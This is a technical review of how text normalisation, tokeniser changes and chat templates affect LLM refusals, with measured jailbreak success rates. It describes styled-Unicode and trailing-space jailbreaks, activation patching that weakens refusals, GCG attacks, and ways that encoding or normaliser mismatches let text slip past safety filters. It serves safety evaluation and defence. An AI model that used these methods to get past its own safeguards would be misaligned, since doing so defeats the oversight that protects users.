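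The 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues are better controlled and give some evidence that unusual characters can weaken refusals. But that evidence comes from one small model, Qwen 3. In that model, the characters that left key words whole had less than half the effect of added spaces.

NFKC normalisation turns all thirteen of Daniel and Pal's mathematical Latin alphabets, as well as full-width text, into ordinary letters, so a model behind an NFKC normaliser would receive the same tokens as for a plain request. NFKC would leave Braille, upside-down text and small capitals unchanged. Small capitals jailbroke 10 of the 15 models, more than any other set, though most of the mathematical alphabets jailbroke 7 or 8.

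Adding NFKC might not always lower the attack success rate. For characters that NFKC converts to plain letters, the rate would match the rate for plain text. This should lower the rate for a model that can read styled text but refuses it less often than plain text. A model that can't read styled text, as Mixtral mostly couldn't, would start to understand the requests and might answer some that it had previously misread. A researcher could measure both effects by running an open-weight model with and without NFKC on the same styled prompts and recording refusals, misunderstandings and harmful answers separately.

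## What do hosted services do to text before the model and its safety filter read it?

To find out how a hosted service processes text, researchers rely on what the company publishes and on clues in the service's responses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a good deal about how they count tokens, but their token-counting guides don't cover whether the services trim spaces, delete invisible characters or convert typed special tokens into real ones.

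The same uncertainty applies to safety filters. A filter may normalise text differently from the main model, so that the two receive different versions of the same message.

### Spaces and invisible characters

Text Completions, an older interface to Anthropic's Claude models, took a whole dialogue as one text, with a label before each speaker's turn. According to Anthropic's *Legacy API*, the service tried to tidy prompts that didn't follow this layout, for instance by removing a space after the last label. Anthropic warned that this clean-up could change and advised developers not to rely on it.

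Claude's newer interface takes each message separately. Some Claude models let developers write the first words of the reply, but according to Anthropic, the service returns an error if those words end in a space. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 reject such openings entirely, according to Anthropic's advice on switching models. Messages containing only spaces can also cause errors. A developer using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, reported such an error in the forum post *Facing sometimes error message text content blocks must contain non-whitespace text*.

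An error is more useful to a tester than silent trimming, because she then knows that the model never received the text. But she can't tell from these rules whether a trailing space in an ordinary message reaches Claude.

AWS, the Amazon business that runs Bedrock, publishes code for deleting tag characters, a block of 128 invisible code points used mostly to build a few flag emojis. The code appears in *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. Customers run it themselves before sending a prompt, so a tester shouldn't assume that Bedrock deletes the characters for them.

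### Token counts

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AWS all offer a function that counts the tokens in a prompt, but the numbers don't all mean the same thing.

OpenAI describes its token count as exact and includes in it the tokens that mark roles and message boundaries. It warns that a count made locally with tiktoken can differ, partly because tool descriptions add tokens. OpenAI's *Get input token counts* has an example for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, in which "Tell me a joke." counts as 11 tokens. With one token per word and one for the full stop, the text would take five, leaving six for structure. OpenAI's estimate for its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models would give seven structural tokens. Either the layout has changed or the number in the example comes from another model.

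An earlier version of Anthropic's *Token counting* called the token count an estimate and said it might include tokens that Anthropic adds automatically and doesn't charge for. Anthropic's *Key improvements over Sonnet 4* mentions similar additions to requests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't specify what they contain.

In *Monitor your token usage by counting tokens before running inference*, AWS promises that its token count will match what the customer would be charged for, which isn't necessarily everything the model receives. If Anthropic adds free tokens to a Claude prompt sent through Bedrock, a count that matches the bill would leave them out. For some Claude models, AWS directs developers to Anthropic's own counting function.

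Google's token-counting function can return one token fewer than the actual request uses for the same input. In Google's *Counting tokens*, the function returns 10 tokens for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." and the request uses 11. The counts are 263 and 264 for a question about a picture, and 300 and 301 for one about a video. A start-of-text token that appears only in the request would explain the difference, but in Google Cloud's *List and count tokens*, a request containing "Why is the sky blue?" uses 6 tokens, which the five words and question mark already account for.

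### Changes of tokeniser between versions

A company can replace a hosted model's tokeniser when it releases a new version. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Willison, a software developer, built a tool for comparing token counts between models. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026), he writes that Opus 4.7 is the first Claude model to change the tokeniser, as far as he can tell.

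Anthropic's announcement, as quoted by Willison, estimated that the same input would produce roughly 1 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Willison measured 1.46 times as many on a system prompt. The current version of Anthropic's *Token counting* puts the increase at roughly 30% and confirms that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos use the same tokeniser in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

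OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, found a larger increase of 32% to 45% (*Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*). It divided Anthropic's token counts by the counts from its own tokeniser and compared the ratios for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The two versions received different prompts, so a change in what people wrote could explain part of the increase. Willison's test avoids this problem by using identical text, but it covers much less material.

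An increase of this size means that the new tokeniser splits many words in a safety tester's prompts differently. If Opus 4.7 refuses more or fewer encoded requests than Opus 4.6, she can't tell whether the new tokeniser or the new training caused the difference.

She can at least detect many such changes by comparing the token counts of the same prompts under both model names. Equal counts don't prove that the tokeniser stayed the same, however. Google Cloud's documentation, for example, lists the tokens of "What's the longest word in the English language?" twice, both times for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both lists split the sentence into the same eleven pieces, but "What" is number 1841 in one and 3689 in the other.

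The list that starts with 1841 probably comes from an older model, with only the model name in the code updated. Its numbers for the apostrophe (235303) and the question mark (235336) are close to Gemma 2's number for the letter q (235317). Both lists have eleven tokens, so someone who compared only the counts would miss the change of vocabulary.

### What is documented and what is not

The table grades the evidence on each point. "Unknown" means that the token-counting guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud don't settle the question.

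| Point | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's input count includes role and boundary tokens | Documented | OpenAI's guide |
| Anthropic may add tokens to a request | Documented | Anthropic's guides, which don't specify the tokens |
| Claude's tokeniser changed with Opus 4.7 | Documented | Anthropic's guide |
| Size of that change on particular text | Inferred by outsiders | Willison's test and OpenRouter's ratios |
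| Anthropic's older interface removed some spaces | Documented | Anthropic's guide, with a warning that this could change |
| Claude on Bedrock rejects messages containing only spaces | Inferred by outsiders | One developer's error message |
| Bedrock customers can delete or block tag characters | Documented | AWS's advice |
| Google lists the tokens of a Gemini prompt | Documented | Google Cloud's guide |
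| Google adds a start-of-text token to requests | Inferred by outsiders | Differences of one token in some of Google's examples |
| Mistral's template changed between tokeniser versions | Documented | Mistral AI's description of its templates |
| Trimming of ordinary user messages at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Unknown | |
| Treatment of invisible characters at the same companies | Unknown | |
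| Treatment of typed special tokens at the same companies | Unknown | |

### Testing a service from outside

A tester can narrow these unknowns by sending pairs of harmless prompts that differ in one detail. For example, she could compare the token counts for "great" typed in ordinary letters and in full-width letters. If the service applied NFKC before counting, the two counts would be the same, so different counts would rule that out. Equal counts would be weaker evidence, because two strings can happen to have the same number of tokens, though coincidence becomes less likely if the counts match for fifty words.

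The counting function may also process text differently from a real request, as Google's figures of 10 and 11 suggest. The count returned with the model's reply is better evidence because it comes from a request the model answered, but it is still only a total. Google Cloud's token list gives the text of every token, so a tester could see whether "x²" had become "x2". But the published examples list only tokens from the user's text, not from the chat template.

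Asking the model to repeat a text can show whether it received a distinction between two characters. Suppose a tester types ten x's and puts either 2 or ² after each one, choosing at random. If the service turned every ² into 2, the model would have a 1 in 1,024 (2^10) chance of reproducing the pattern by guessing. A correct copy is strong evidence that the difference survived, although it doesn't show which tokens represented it.

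An incorrect copy is much harder to interpret, because the service may have changed the input, the model may have made a copying error, or other software may have changed the text after the model wrote it. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, text that Claude passed to other programs sometimes lost the line breaks at its end. Anthropic describes this as a bug and gives the example of a to-do list that lost its final line break. A tester who saw only the saved list could easily have blamed the model.

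Some services also return the probability of each token in a reply. A tester could send "hello there" many times with a space at the end and many times without one, then compare the average probability of the reply's first word. If the averages differ more than they normally would for identical requests, the space probably reached the model. If they don't, the service may have trimmed the space, or the model may have received it and responded the same way.

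These probabilities cover only part of the output and none of the prompt. OpenAI says some of its models write formatting tokens that appear in neither the visible reply nor the list of probabilities. The reported number of output tokens can therefore exceed the number a tester can see, even when the model did no hidden reasoning.

None of these tests proves exactly what the model received, because several different token sequences could produce the same result.

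### One model on several hosts

Companies that host the same open-weight model each choose their own serving software, chat template and text clean-up. Two hosts of Llama 3 can therefore send the model different tokens for the same message.

Llama 3's template adds ten tokens to a conversation with a single user message. The message "hello there" takes two tokens, so the whole prompt takes twelve. A trailing space adds another token if the host keeps it.

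The table shows three hypothetical hosts. Host C has a bug that inserts the start-of-text token twice, which can happen when both the template code and the tokeniser add one.

| Host | Treatment of the final space | Start-of-text tokens | Count with the space | Count without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps it | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| B | Removes it | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| C | Removes it | 2 | 13 | 13 |

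Hosts A and C both report thirteen tokens for the message with the space, even though their models receive different prompts. Counting the message without the space as well distinguishes them. The template adds the same number of tokens each time, so any difference between the two counts comes from the space. The difference is one for A, which keeps the space, and zero for the other hosts, which trim it. C still reports thirteen tokens without the space, but anyone can run the Llama 3 tokeniser and find that the count should be twelve, which shows that C adds an extra token.

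This works because Llama 3's tokeniser and template are public, but it can't detect a change that leaves the counts the same, such as a different date in the system message.

Two hosts of the same model may give different answers even if they handle text identically, because one may store the model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory, or the two may use different settings for choosing among likely tokens. If both hosts accept token numbers, as Fireworks AI's service does, a researcher can send them the same sequence. Provided neither host alters the numbers, any remaining difference must come from something other than the template, the clean-up or the tokeniser.

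### When the filter and the model receive different text

A company that runs a separate safety filter sends every message to both the filter and the main model. Each may have its own normaliser and tokeniser, so the filter can check a different version of the text from the one the main model receives.

Suppose a maths site uses Llama 3 as a tutor and a filter built on T5 to block false statements. T5's normaliser turns ² into 2. If a pupil types "3² = 9", the tutor receives the true statement as typed, but the filter receives "32 = 9" and blocks it.

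In this example, the mismatch causes a false alarm, but mismatches can also cause filters to miss text they should catch. Researchers have shown that altered text can get past filters, and AWS attributes this partly to models and the surrounding software interpreting the same characters differently.

The obvious remedy is to normalise the message once and send the result to both programs. This works only if any changes the programs' own normalisers then make to the text are the same. The table shows how four possible clean-up steps affect the pupil's message.

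| Shared clean-up | Filter receives | Tutor receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 = 9 | 3² = 9 |
| NFC | 32 = 9 | 3² = 9 |
| NFKC | 32 = 9 | 32 = 9 |
| Custom rule that writes ² as "squared" | 3 squared = 9 | 3 squared = 9 |

NFC has no effect because it doesn't replace ². NFKC makes the two inputs identical, but both are now wrong, so the tutor might start correcting a pupil who made no mistake. The custom rule solves the problem because it keeps the meaning and produces text that neither normaliser changes. But a developer would need many such rules to cover ordinary mathematics.

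The shared clean-up may also need more than one pass. Suppose a program applies NFC and then deletes zero-width spaces. If someone types an e, a zero-width space and a combining accent, NFC can't join the letter and the accent because the invisible character separates them. Deleting it leaves an e followed by the accent, which NFC would now merge into é. AWS describes a similar problem in Java programs, where deleting a character can join the pieces on either side into a new character. AWS solves this by repeating the clean-up until the text stops changing.

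Another option is to choose a filter that uses the main model's tokeniser, as Llama Guard does with Llama 3. With the same settings, both programs split a message the same way. The filter can still misjudge the message, as Llama Guard did with some harmful requests in the tests by Geh and colleagues.

Normalisation also doesn't decode encoded text. The main model and its safety filter might both receive the string cGVuZ3Vpbg==, but only the main model might recognise it as "penguin" in base64. AWS points out in *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that encoded text can appear in the model's reply as well as in the prompt. A filter that screens only prompts would miss an encoded reply to an ordinary-looking request.

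### Checking that both programs read text alike

Before putting a filter into service, a company can test whether it normalises text differently from the main model. The company runs harmless strings through both normalisers, then records and compares the outputs. The test needs strings that normalisers often treat differently, such as "café" with each kind of é, "x²", full-width letters, double spaces, a Persian word with a non-joiner and a family emoji.

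Comparing the normalisers' output can miss characters that are lost during tokenisation. A tokeniser that isn't byte-level may have no token for a rare character and replace it with a general "unknown" token. Turning each program's tokens back into text would reveal this loss. Including a long document would also show whether the filter receives the end of the text, since it may accept fewer tokens than the main model.

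The company should repeat the test whenever it updates either program. For example, when Anthropic introduced a tokeniser that produced about 30% more tokens for the same text, any limit set in tokens covered less text. An outside tester can run the same comparison only if both programs are open-weight.

### False alarms in ordinary text

A service could also keep the raw message, clean a copy and treat any difference as suspicious. This would detect many disguised words, but it would also flag a great deal of ordinary writing, as the table shows. The last column covers clean-up that deletes zero-width and tag characters.

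| Ordinary text | Changed by NFKC? | Changed by deleting invisible characters? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian: Привет, мир! ("Hello, world!") | No | No |
| Korean: 안녕하세요 ("Hello") | No | No |
| Chinese: 你好，世界！ ("Hello, world!") | Yes, the punctuation becomes narrow | No |
| Thai: น้ำ ("water") | Yes, the last character becomes two | No |
| French: "Ça va ?" with a no-break space before the question mark | Yes, the space becomes an ordinary one | No |
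| English: "Wait…" with a single ellipsis character | Yes, it becomes three full stops | No |
| Persian: می‌خواهم ("I want") | No | Yes, the two parts run together |
| The flag of England emoji | No | Yes, it becomes a plain black flag |

Chinese writers use full-width commas in ordinary sentences, so a rule that flagged every message NFKC changes would flag a large share of Chinese messages and hardly any Russian ones.

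Even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms could far outnumber real cases. Suppose a service receives a million messages, 200 of which contain deliberately disguised words, and cleaning changes 5% of the ordinary ones. A rule that flags every message changed by cleaning would flag about 50,000 ordinary messages and the 200 disguised ones. Only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct, so it would be unreasonable to block every flagged message.

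It is better to run the filter on both versions and act if it judges either one harmful. When cleaning doesn't change a message, the second check adds nothing. The extra false alarms can therefore come only from ordinary messages that cleaning changes:

extra false alarms ≤ share of ordinary messages changed × false alarm rate on their cleaned versions

If cleaning changes 5% of ordinary messages and the filter wrongly flags 1% of those cleaned versions, checking the cleaned text as well as the raw text adds at most 5 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary messages. If cleaning changes 90% of messages, as it might on a Chinese-language service, the maximum rises to 90. The actual number would often be lower, because the filter will already have flagged some of these messages in their raw form.

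These rates are illustrative, and real ones depend on the filter and the language. The small rise in false refusals that Li and colleagues measured with Llama Guard 3 applies only to English prompts. A company with users in many languages would have to measure the rate separately in each.

Blocking invisible characters outright has a similar drawback. AWS suggests settings for Guardrails, Bedrock's filtering service, that detect or block messages containing tag characters. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain these characters, so a harmless message that includes one could trigger the filter. For this reason, AWS recommends testing the settings on a service's expected traffic. It also offers the alternative of deleting the characters, which lets the message through, but the model then sees only a plain black flag. For most services, that seems better than refusing the message.

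## Why does the chat template affect whether a model refuses?

Clean-up and safety filters process the user's message, but the model also receives the chat template around it. Several of the template's tokens come between the message and the reply, and they are the same whether the message is a greeting or a harmful request. Experiments on small open-weight models suggest that whether a model refuses depends heavily on information it has gathered at these tokens.

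### One message in two templates

The table shows "hello there" in the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 templates used in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), with one token per row.

| Position | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | start-of-text marker | start-of-text marker |
| Before the message | marker that opens a header | marker that opens a turn |
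| Before the message | "user" | "user" |
| Before the message | marker that closes the header | line break |
| Before the message | blank line | (none) |
| Message | "hello" | "hello" |
| Message | " there" | " there" |
| Between message and reply | end-of-turn marker | end-of-turn marker |
| Between message and reply | marker that opens a header | line break |
| Between message and reply | "assistant" | marker that opens a turn |
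| Between message and reply | marker that closes the header | "model" |
| Between message and reply | blank line | line break |

Both templates put five fixed tokens after the user's message. A model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so these five can carry information about what the user asked, unlike the tokens before the message. The model chooses the first word of its reply at the last of the five.

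These fixed tokens mark roles and give no instructions, unlike a system message such as "Answer in French", which a developer can rewrite or leave out. The templates in the table have no system message. A system message normally comes before the user's message, so it can affect a refusal only through later tokens that attend to it.

### A space after the template

Some models are very sensitive to changes at the end of the chat template. When an error in an experiment added a space there, a model called Vicuna started answering harmful requests. Lin, Brown and colleagues then tested eight open models on 100 requests from AdvBench (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2024). The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered, for versions with 6 to 8 billion parameters.

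| Model | Normal template | Space added after it |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral | 21% | 58% |
| MPT | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues count six of the eight models as vulnerable, but the effect is large in only four. Falcon already answered most requests with its normal template, and MPT answered only six more when the space was added. The scoring was also crude, since it counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. When the first authors checked 80 replies by hand, they agreed with this rule on 74.

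Their explanation is that the tokeniser usually puts a space in the same token as the word after it, so a space rarely forms a token by itself. In 10,000 texts from C4, a public collection of web pages, these lone spaces came before numbers more often than before anything else. A model that receives a lone space at the end of its prompt may therefore begin with a number, as if writing a list, and numbered lists are seldom refusals. The replies fit this explanation, since no model began with a number under the normal template, but many did after the space.

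Llama 2 already begins every reply with a space, which may be why an extra one did no harm. To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, adding a space to the start of each example for one copy. When a space followed the template, the copy trained with spaces answered 23% of the harmful requests and the other answered 99%. This is good evidence that the effect of a lone space depends on training, but it doesn't explain why Llama 3 resisted. The copy trained with spaces was also still vulnerable to other punctuation marks.

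Users can't produce this effect from a chat window, because a space typed at the end of a message comes before the end-of-turn marker, not after the whole template.

### What the model gathers at the template's tokens

Leong and colleagues looked for the cause inside six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same number of tokens. They then measured attention, the weights that determine how much information a model takes from each earlier token. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. For each head, they added up the weight that the last token of the prompt gave to the message, did the same for the template tokens after it, and calculated a shift for each:

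shift = average weight for harmful requests − average weight for harmless requests

In Llama 3 8B, the average shift in attention was −0.05 for the message and +0.045 for the template tokens. One head focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request, but on "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful. Llama 2 fitted the pattern less well, with a shift of −0.178 for the message but only +0.025 for the template tokens. Most of the rest went to the first token of the prompt, where heads often direct attention when there is no useful information to collect.

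Attention alone doesn't show that the information affects the decision, so Leong and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful request, but replaced the information that some heads took from the template tokens with what the same heads took from those tokens on a harmless request. In a separate run, they replaced the information from the message instead. They scored each run with a probe, a simple formula that measures whether the model's final activations are more like those for harmless or harmful requests. Replacing the template information in a small number of heads moved the score a long way towards harmless, much further than replacing the message information did.

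Leong and colleagues then kept the template replacement in place while the models wrote full replies to requests from HarmBench. The attack success rate roughly matched or exceeded those of three established jailbreak methods, with the clearest advantage on the two Llama 3 models. They had chosen the share of heads that worked best for each model, so these rates show how strong the effect can be rather than its typical strength. The method requires control of the model's internals, which users of a hosted service don't have.

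The role markers come after the request, so the model can store a summary of the request there, and patching replaces that summary with one of a different request. The effect of patching therefore doesn't show that the markers contain a safety rule. One patched reply to a harmful request opened with "A simple math problem!" and then answered the original request. The opening apparently came from the substituted summary, while the rest of the reply still drew on the user's message.

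The position of the template tokens may matter as much as their content. Leong and colleagues found that when a prompt for Gemma 2 ended in a quotation mark, the mark carried a similar signal to the template tokens, but they tested this with only one pair of requests.

### Checking for harm during the reply

If a model detects harmful requests mainly before it starts writing, a jailbreak that prevents this may work for the whole reply. In Llama 3, successful jailbreaks weakened the signal of harm at every template position. When jailbreaks failed, the signal started low but recovered in the middle layers at the last few positions.

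Leong and colleagues tried to detach the safety mechanism from the template by repeating the check as the model wrote. They calculated a direction d that points from typical activations for harmless requests towards those for harmful ones, using the last template token. For each token of the reply, with activations x, they applied a rule at one middle layer:

if x · d > λ, replace x with x + αd

The product x · d measures the strength of the harm signal, λ is the threshold for acting, and α sets the size of the change. Strengthening the signal makes the model more likely to refuse. The table shows attack success rates for three jailbreak methods. AIM is a fixed role-play prompt, AmpleGCG adds text written by a specially trained model, and PAIR uses a model to repeatedly rewrite the request.

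| Model and method | Normal | Safety mechanism detached |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

These are large reductions, but Leong and colleagues used replies obtained with PAIR or AmpleGCG to choose the layer and token for the check. AIM was the only attack they didn't use for that choice, and only Gemma was vulnerable to it. They also don't report how often the altered models refused harmless requests. "Detached" is a generous description, because the method adds a later check without changing the model's parameters, and the model still relies on the template for its first decision, as Leong and colleagues acknowledge.

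In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) check a partly written reply for harm by inserting the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, as if the model were about to start again. A probe on the activations at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families. Probes on the last word the model had written did consistently worse.

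In Llama 3.1, the word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal and a plain line break gave a weaker one, so position can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the signal to safety training, in which refusals repeatedly follow these tokens. This is plausible, but a more direct test would be to train a model to refuse after a different marker and see whether the signal moves.

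Zhang and colleagues built two defences on this finding. In one, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted marker on a side branch, and the service stops the main reply if those tokens contain a refusal. The other applies the probe and needs no extra writing. In a severe test, they gave Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply to continue. On AdvBench requests, the unprotected model refused to continue in 0.4% of cases, compared with 90.8% with the side branch and 100% with the probe. On HEx-PHI requests, the figures were 1.3%, 79.2% and 99.7%.

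The probe also raised few false alarms, flagging 0.4% of replies on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. That figure excludes Gemma's own refusals. Gemma refused 14% of those prompts, and adding a probe wouldn't change that.

The side branch also worked on a hosted model, Claude Sonnet 4. After 100 tokens of harmful text, the model refused to continue less than 25% of the time without the side branch, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500 tokens. Outsiders can't repeat this test on Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, which don't accept prewritten openings to their responses. The probe needs the model's activations, so for most hosted models only the company running the model could use it.

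Models that reason in writing before they answer can form a refusal at more than one point. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that, in poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal refusal score drops sharply at the template tokens just before the answer. Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 showed little or no drop. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, the same model refused or complied depending on what it had written in its reasoning.

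### Role markers and system messages in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model for a particular task can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that this effect depends on which templates the developer uses for training and testing. The experiments also separate the effect of role markers from that of a system message.

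Before any fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B gave fully harmful answers to 11.8% of 400 harmful requests when they were formatted as plain text without the model's role markers. With the markers, the rate was 2.8%. Adding Meta's recommended system message, which asks the model to be helpful and safe, reduced the rate to zero.

Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on school mathematics problems, using a different template each time. The table gives the attack success rates on the same 400 requests. The rates for fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs.

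| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with role markers only | Tested with role markers and safety message |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain text | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Role markers only | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Role markers and safety message | 6.8% | 18.1% |

The model complied most often when training and testing both included the safety message. This is likely because every training example showed the model answering a question after that message, so it tended to comply when the message appeared again. Fine-tuning without the message largely preserved the model's association between the message and refusal.

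Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without the safety message and adding it at deployment. With this strategy, Llama 2 kept most of its improvement from fine-tuning. It solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 33.4% when both fine-tuning and deployment used role markers alone, and 20.3% before fine-tuning. They report that the strategy also reduced unsafe behaviour in Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

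Both tests in the last row of the table use the same role markers, so the system message accounts for the difference between 6.8% and 18.1%. If researchers report only that they used "the Llama 2 template", readers can't tell which of these conditions they tested, and the choice could change the attack success rate considerably.

### Does the correct template always make a model safer?

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found that restoring a missing chat template made one model refuse more, as expected if refusals depend on the template, but made another refuse less. They tested 210 harmful questions, both as complete sentences and cut off mid-sentence. The table shows the attack success rates.

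| Model and prompt | Complete questions | Broken-off questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no template | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with template | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B, no template | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, with template | 42.4% | 65.5% |

For Llama, the template roughly halved the rate on complete questions and almost removed the extra risk from broken-off ones. The end-of-turn marker may explain the second effect. It marks the user's message as finished, so the model begins a new turn instead of completing the sentence. But Qwen's template has this marker too, and the gap between complete and broken-off questions grew from 8 points to 23 when the template was used.

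The increase for Qwen on complete questions, from 51 successes to 89, is too large to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues say the effect depends on the model and don't test why it occurs. The template may make Qwen better at answering as well as at refusing. Without a template, a model may continue the user's text instead of answering it. In one of their examples, the larger Qwen 3 32B responded to a complete question by adding more sentences in the user's voice. If the 4B model often does the same, it will have a low attack success rate without a template because it rarely answers anything. Adding the template would then produce more real answers, including harmful ones.

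The scoring could also explain part of the increase. An automatic judge rated each reply from 0 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a success, even though the judge's instructions allowed safe replies to score up to 0.2. The instructions gave a general explanation of cybersecurity as an example of a reply scoring 0.2. Kim and colleagues note that Qwen tends to reinterpret a harmful request in a safe way instead of refusing outright, so some of the successes counted for Qwen may be safe replies.

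Under a stricter threshold, which counted only scores above 0.5 as successes, the overall success rate on complete questions fell from 26.4% to 13.8%. The paper doesn't report this drop separately for prompts with and without a template, so Qwen's increase might shrink or disappear under stricter scoring.

The system message is another possible cause. Kim and colleagues don't say whether either template included one, so in the "with template" condition one model could have received only role markers while the other also received instructions. Testing each model with the markers alone, and then with the same system message added, would show how much the markers and the message each contribute. Counting refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant replies separately would show whether Qwen became less cautious or just started answering the question.

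## How much do wrapper and token-handling errors change reported jailbreak rates?

Whether a model refuses a request depends partly on the tokens around it, so researchers who format those tokens differently may get different results from the same model and requests. In the experiments below, most differences in set-up changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than ten percentage points, but a few changed it by about thirty or more.

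Some wrapper and token-handling errors lower an attack's reported success rate, which makes the model seem safer than it is. Others raise the rate by including successes that no user of a text-only service could obtain.

### One attack in six set-ups

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B in six slightly different ways, all of which they describe as honest attempts that a researcher might make. GCG adds a string of tokens to a request and repeatedly revises the string to make a compliant reply more likely. Each set-up used the first 100 requests in HarmBench and 250 rounds of revision.

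| Chat template | Token filter | Number format | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | nanoGCG's | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

The top row is the natural baseline. It uses Meta's recommended template, a strict filter that discards prompts no user could send, and 16-bit parameters. Hugging Face's library has its own default template for the model, so a researcher who never looked at the template would probably get the 85% result.

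nanoGCG is a widely used version of the attack with a less thorough filter, which made a difference of only one request in 100. Allowing characters outside ASCII gives the program more to choose from, yet the ASR fell slightly. The 8-bit format has nothing to do with tokens, but researchers with small computers often use it to save memory.

Removing the system message had by far the largest effect, lowering the ASR by 30 points compared with Meta's template and 38 points compared with Hugging Face's. Lyu and colleagues found that adding a system message to Llama 2 reduced harmful answers, but their message contained an instruction to be safe, whereas Meta's example for Llama 3.1 opens with two lines of dates. A system message can therefore make a model look more or less safe, depending on the model, the attack and what the message contains.

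All these rates are high partly because Beyer and colleagues tested the prompt after every revision and counted a request as a success if any reply was harmful. With 250 replies per request, a judge's occasional mistakes also add up. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would record a false success on about 22% of requests. The 77% is therefore not comparable with a rate from a study that tests only the final prompt.

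### Checking the comparisons

The paper's text reports that Meta's template with a strict filter lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by "8%" and that the 8-bit model's ASR is "14%" lower. Both figures are percentage-point differences from the 85% result, equivalent to relative reductions of 9% and 16%.

The 14-point drop in attack success rate (ASR), from 85% to 71%, reflects both the 8-bit format and a change from Hugging Face's template to Meta's. With Meta's template in both cases, the 8-bit format lowered the ASR by only 6 points, from 77% to 71%.

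What changed in the 8-point comparison is less clear, because the 85% set-up used the filter from the official GCG code according to the text, but the strict filter according to the table. The discrepancy probably matters little, since changing the filter moved the ASR by only one point with Meta's template. Most of the 8 points would then come from the template either way.

Chance could also explain some of the smaller gaps. With 100 requests, an ASR of 77% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. All six set-ups used the same requests, which can make the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how many results changed in each direction. If Hugging Face's template turned 8 failures into successes and changed nothing else, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. If it turned 14 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures,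 the gap would still be 8 points, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 12% of the time.

The drop without a system message is much too large to be chance. The other results suggest that the ASR can vary by several points between reasonable set-ups, but they don't reliably measure each setting's effect. In a warning about small test sets, Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%, and their own table uses fewer requests per row.

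### How a missing space makes a model look safer

GCG measures its progress by the probability that the model's reply will open with certain words, such as "Sure, here is". The researcher has to supply these words as tokens in exact positions. Llama 2 begins its replies with a space, so the expected opening needs a space token too. If the researcher leaves it out, every later token is one place too early.

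The table shows this for a harmless request, "Write a poem about rain", with the tokens slightly simplified.

| Position in the reply | What the model usually writes | Correct target | Misaligned target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (space) | (space) | Sure |
| 2 | Sure | Sure | , |
| 3 | , | , | here |
| 4 | here | here | is |

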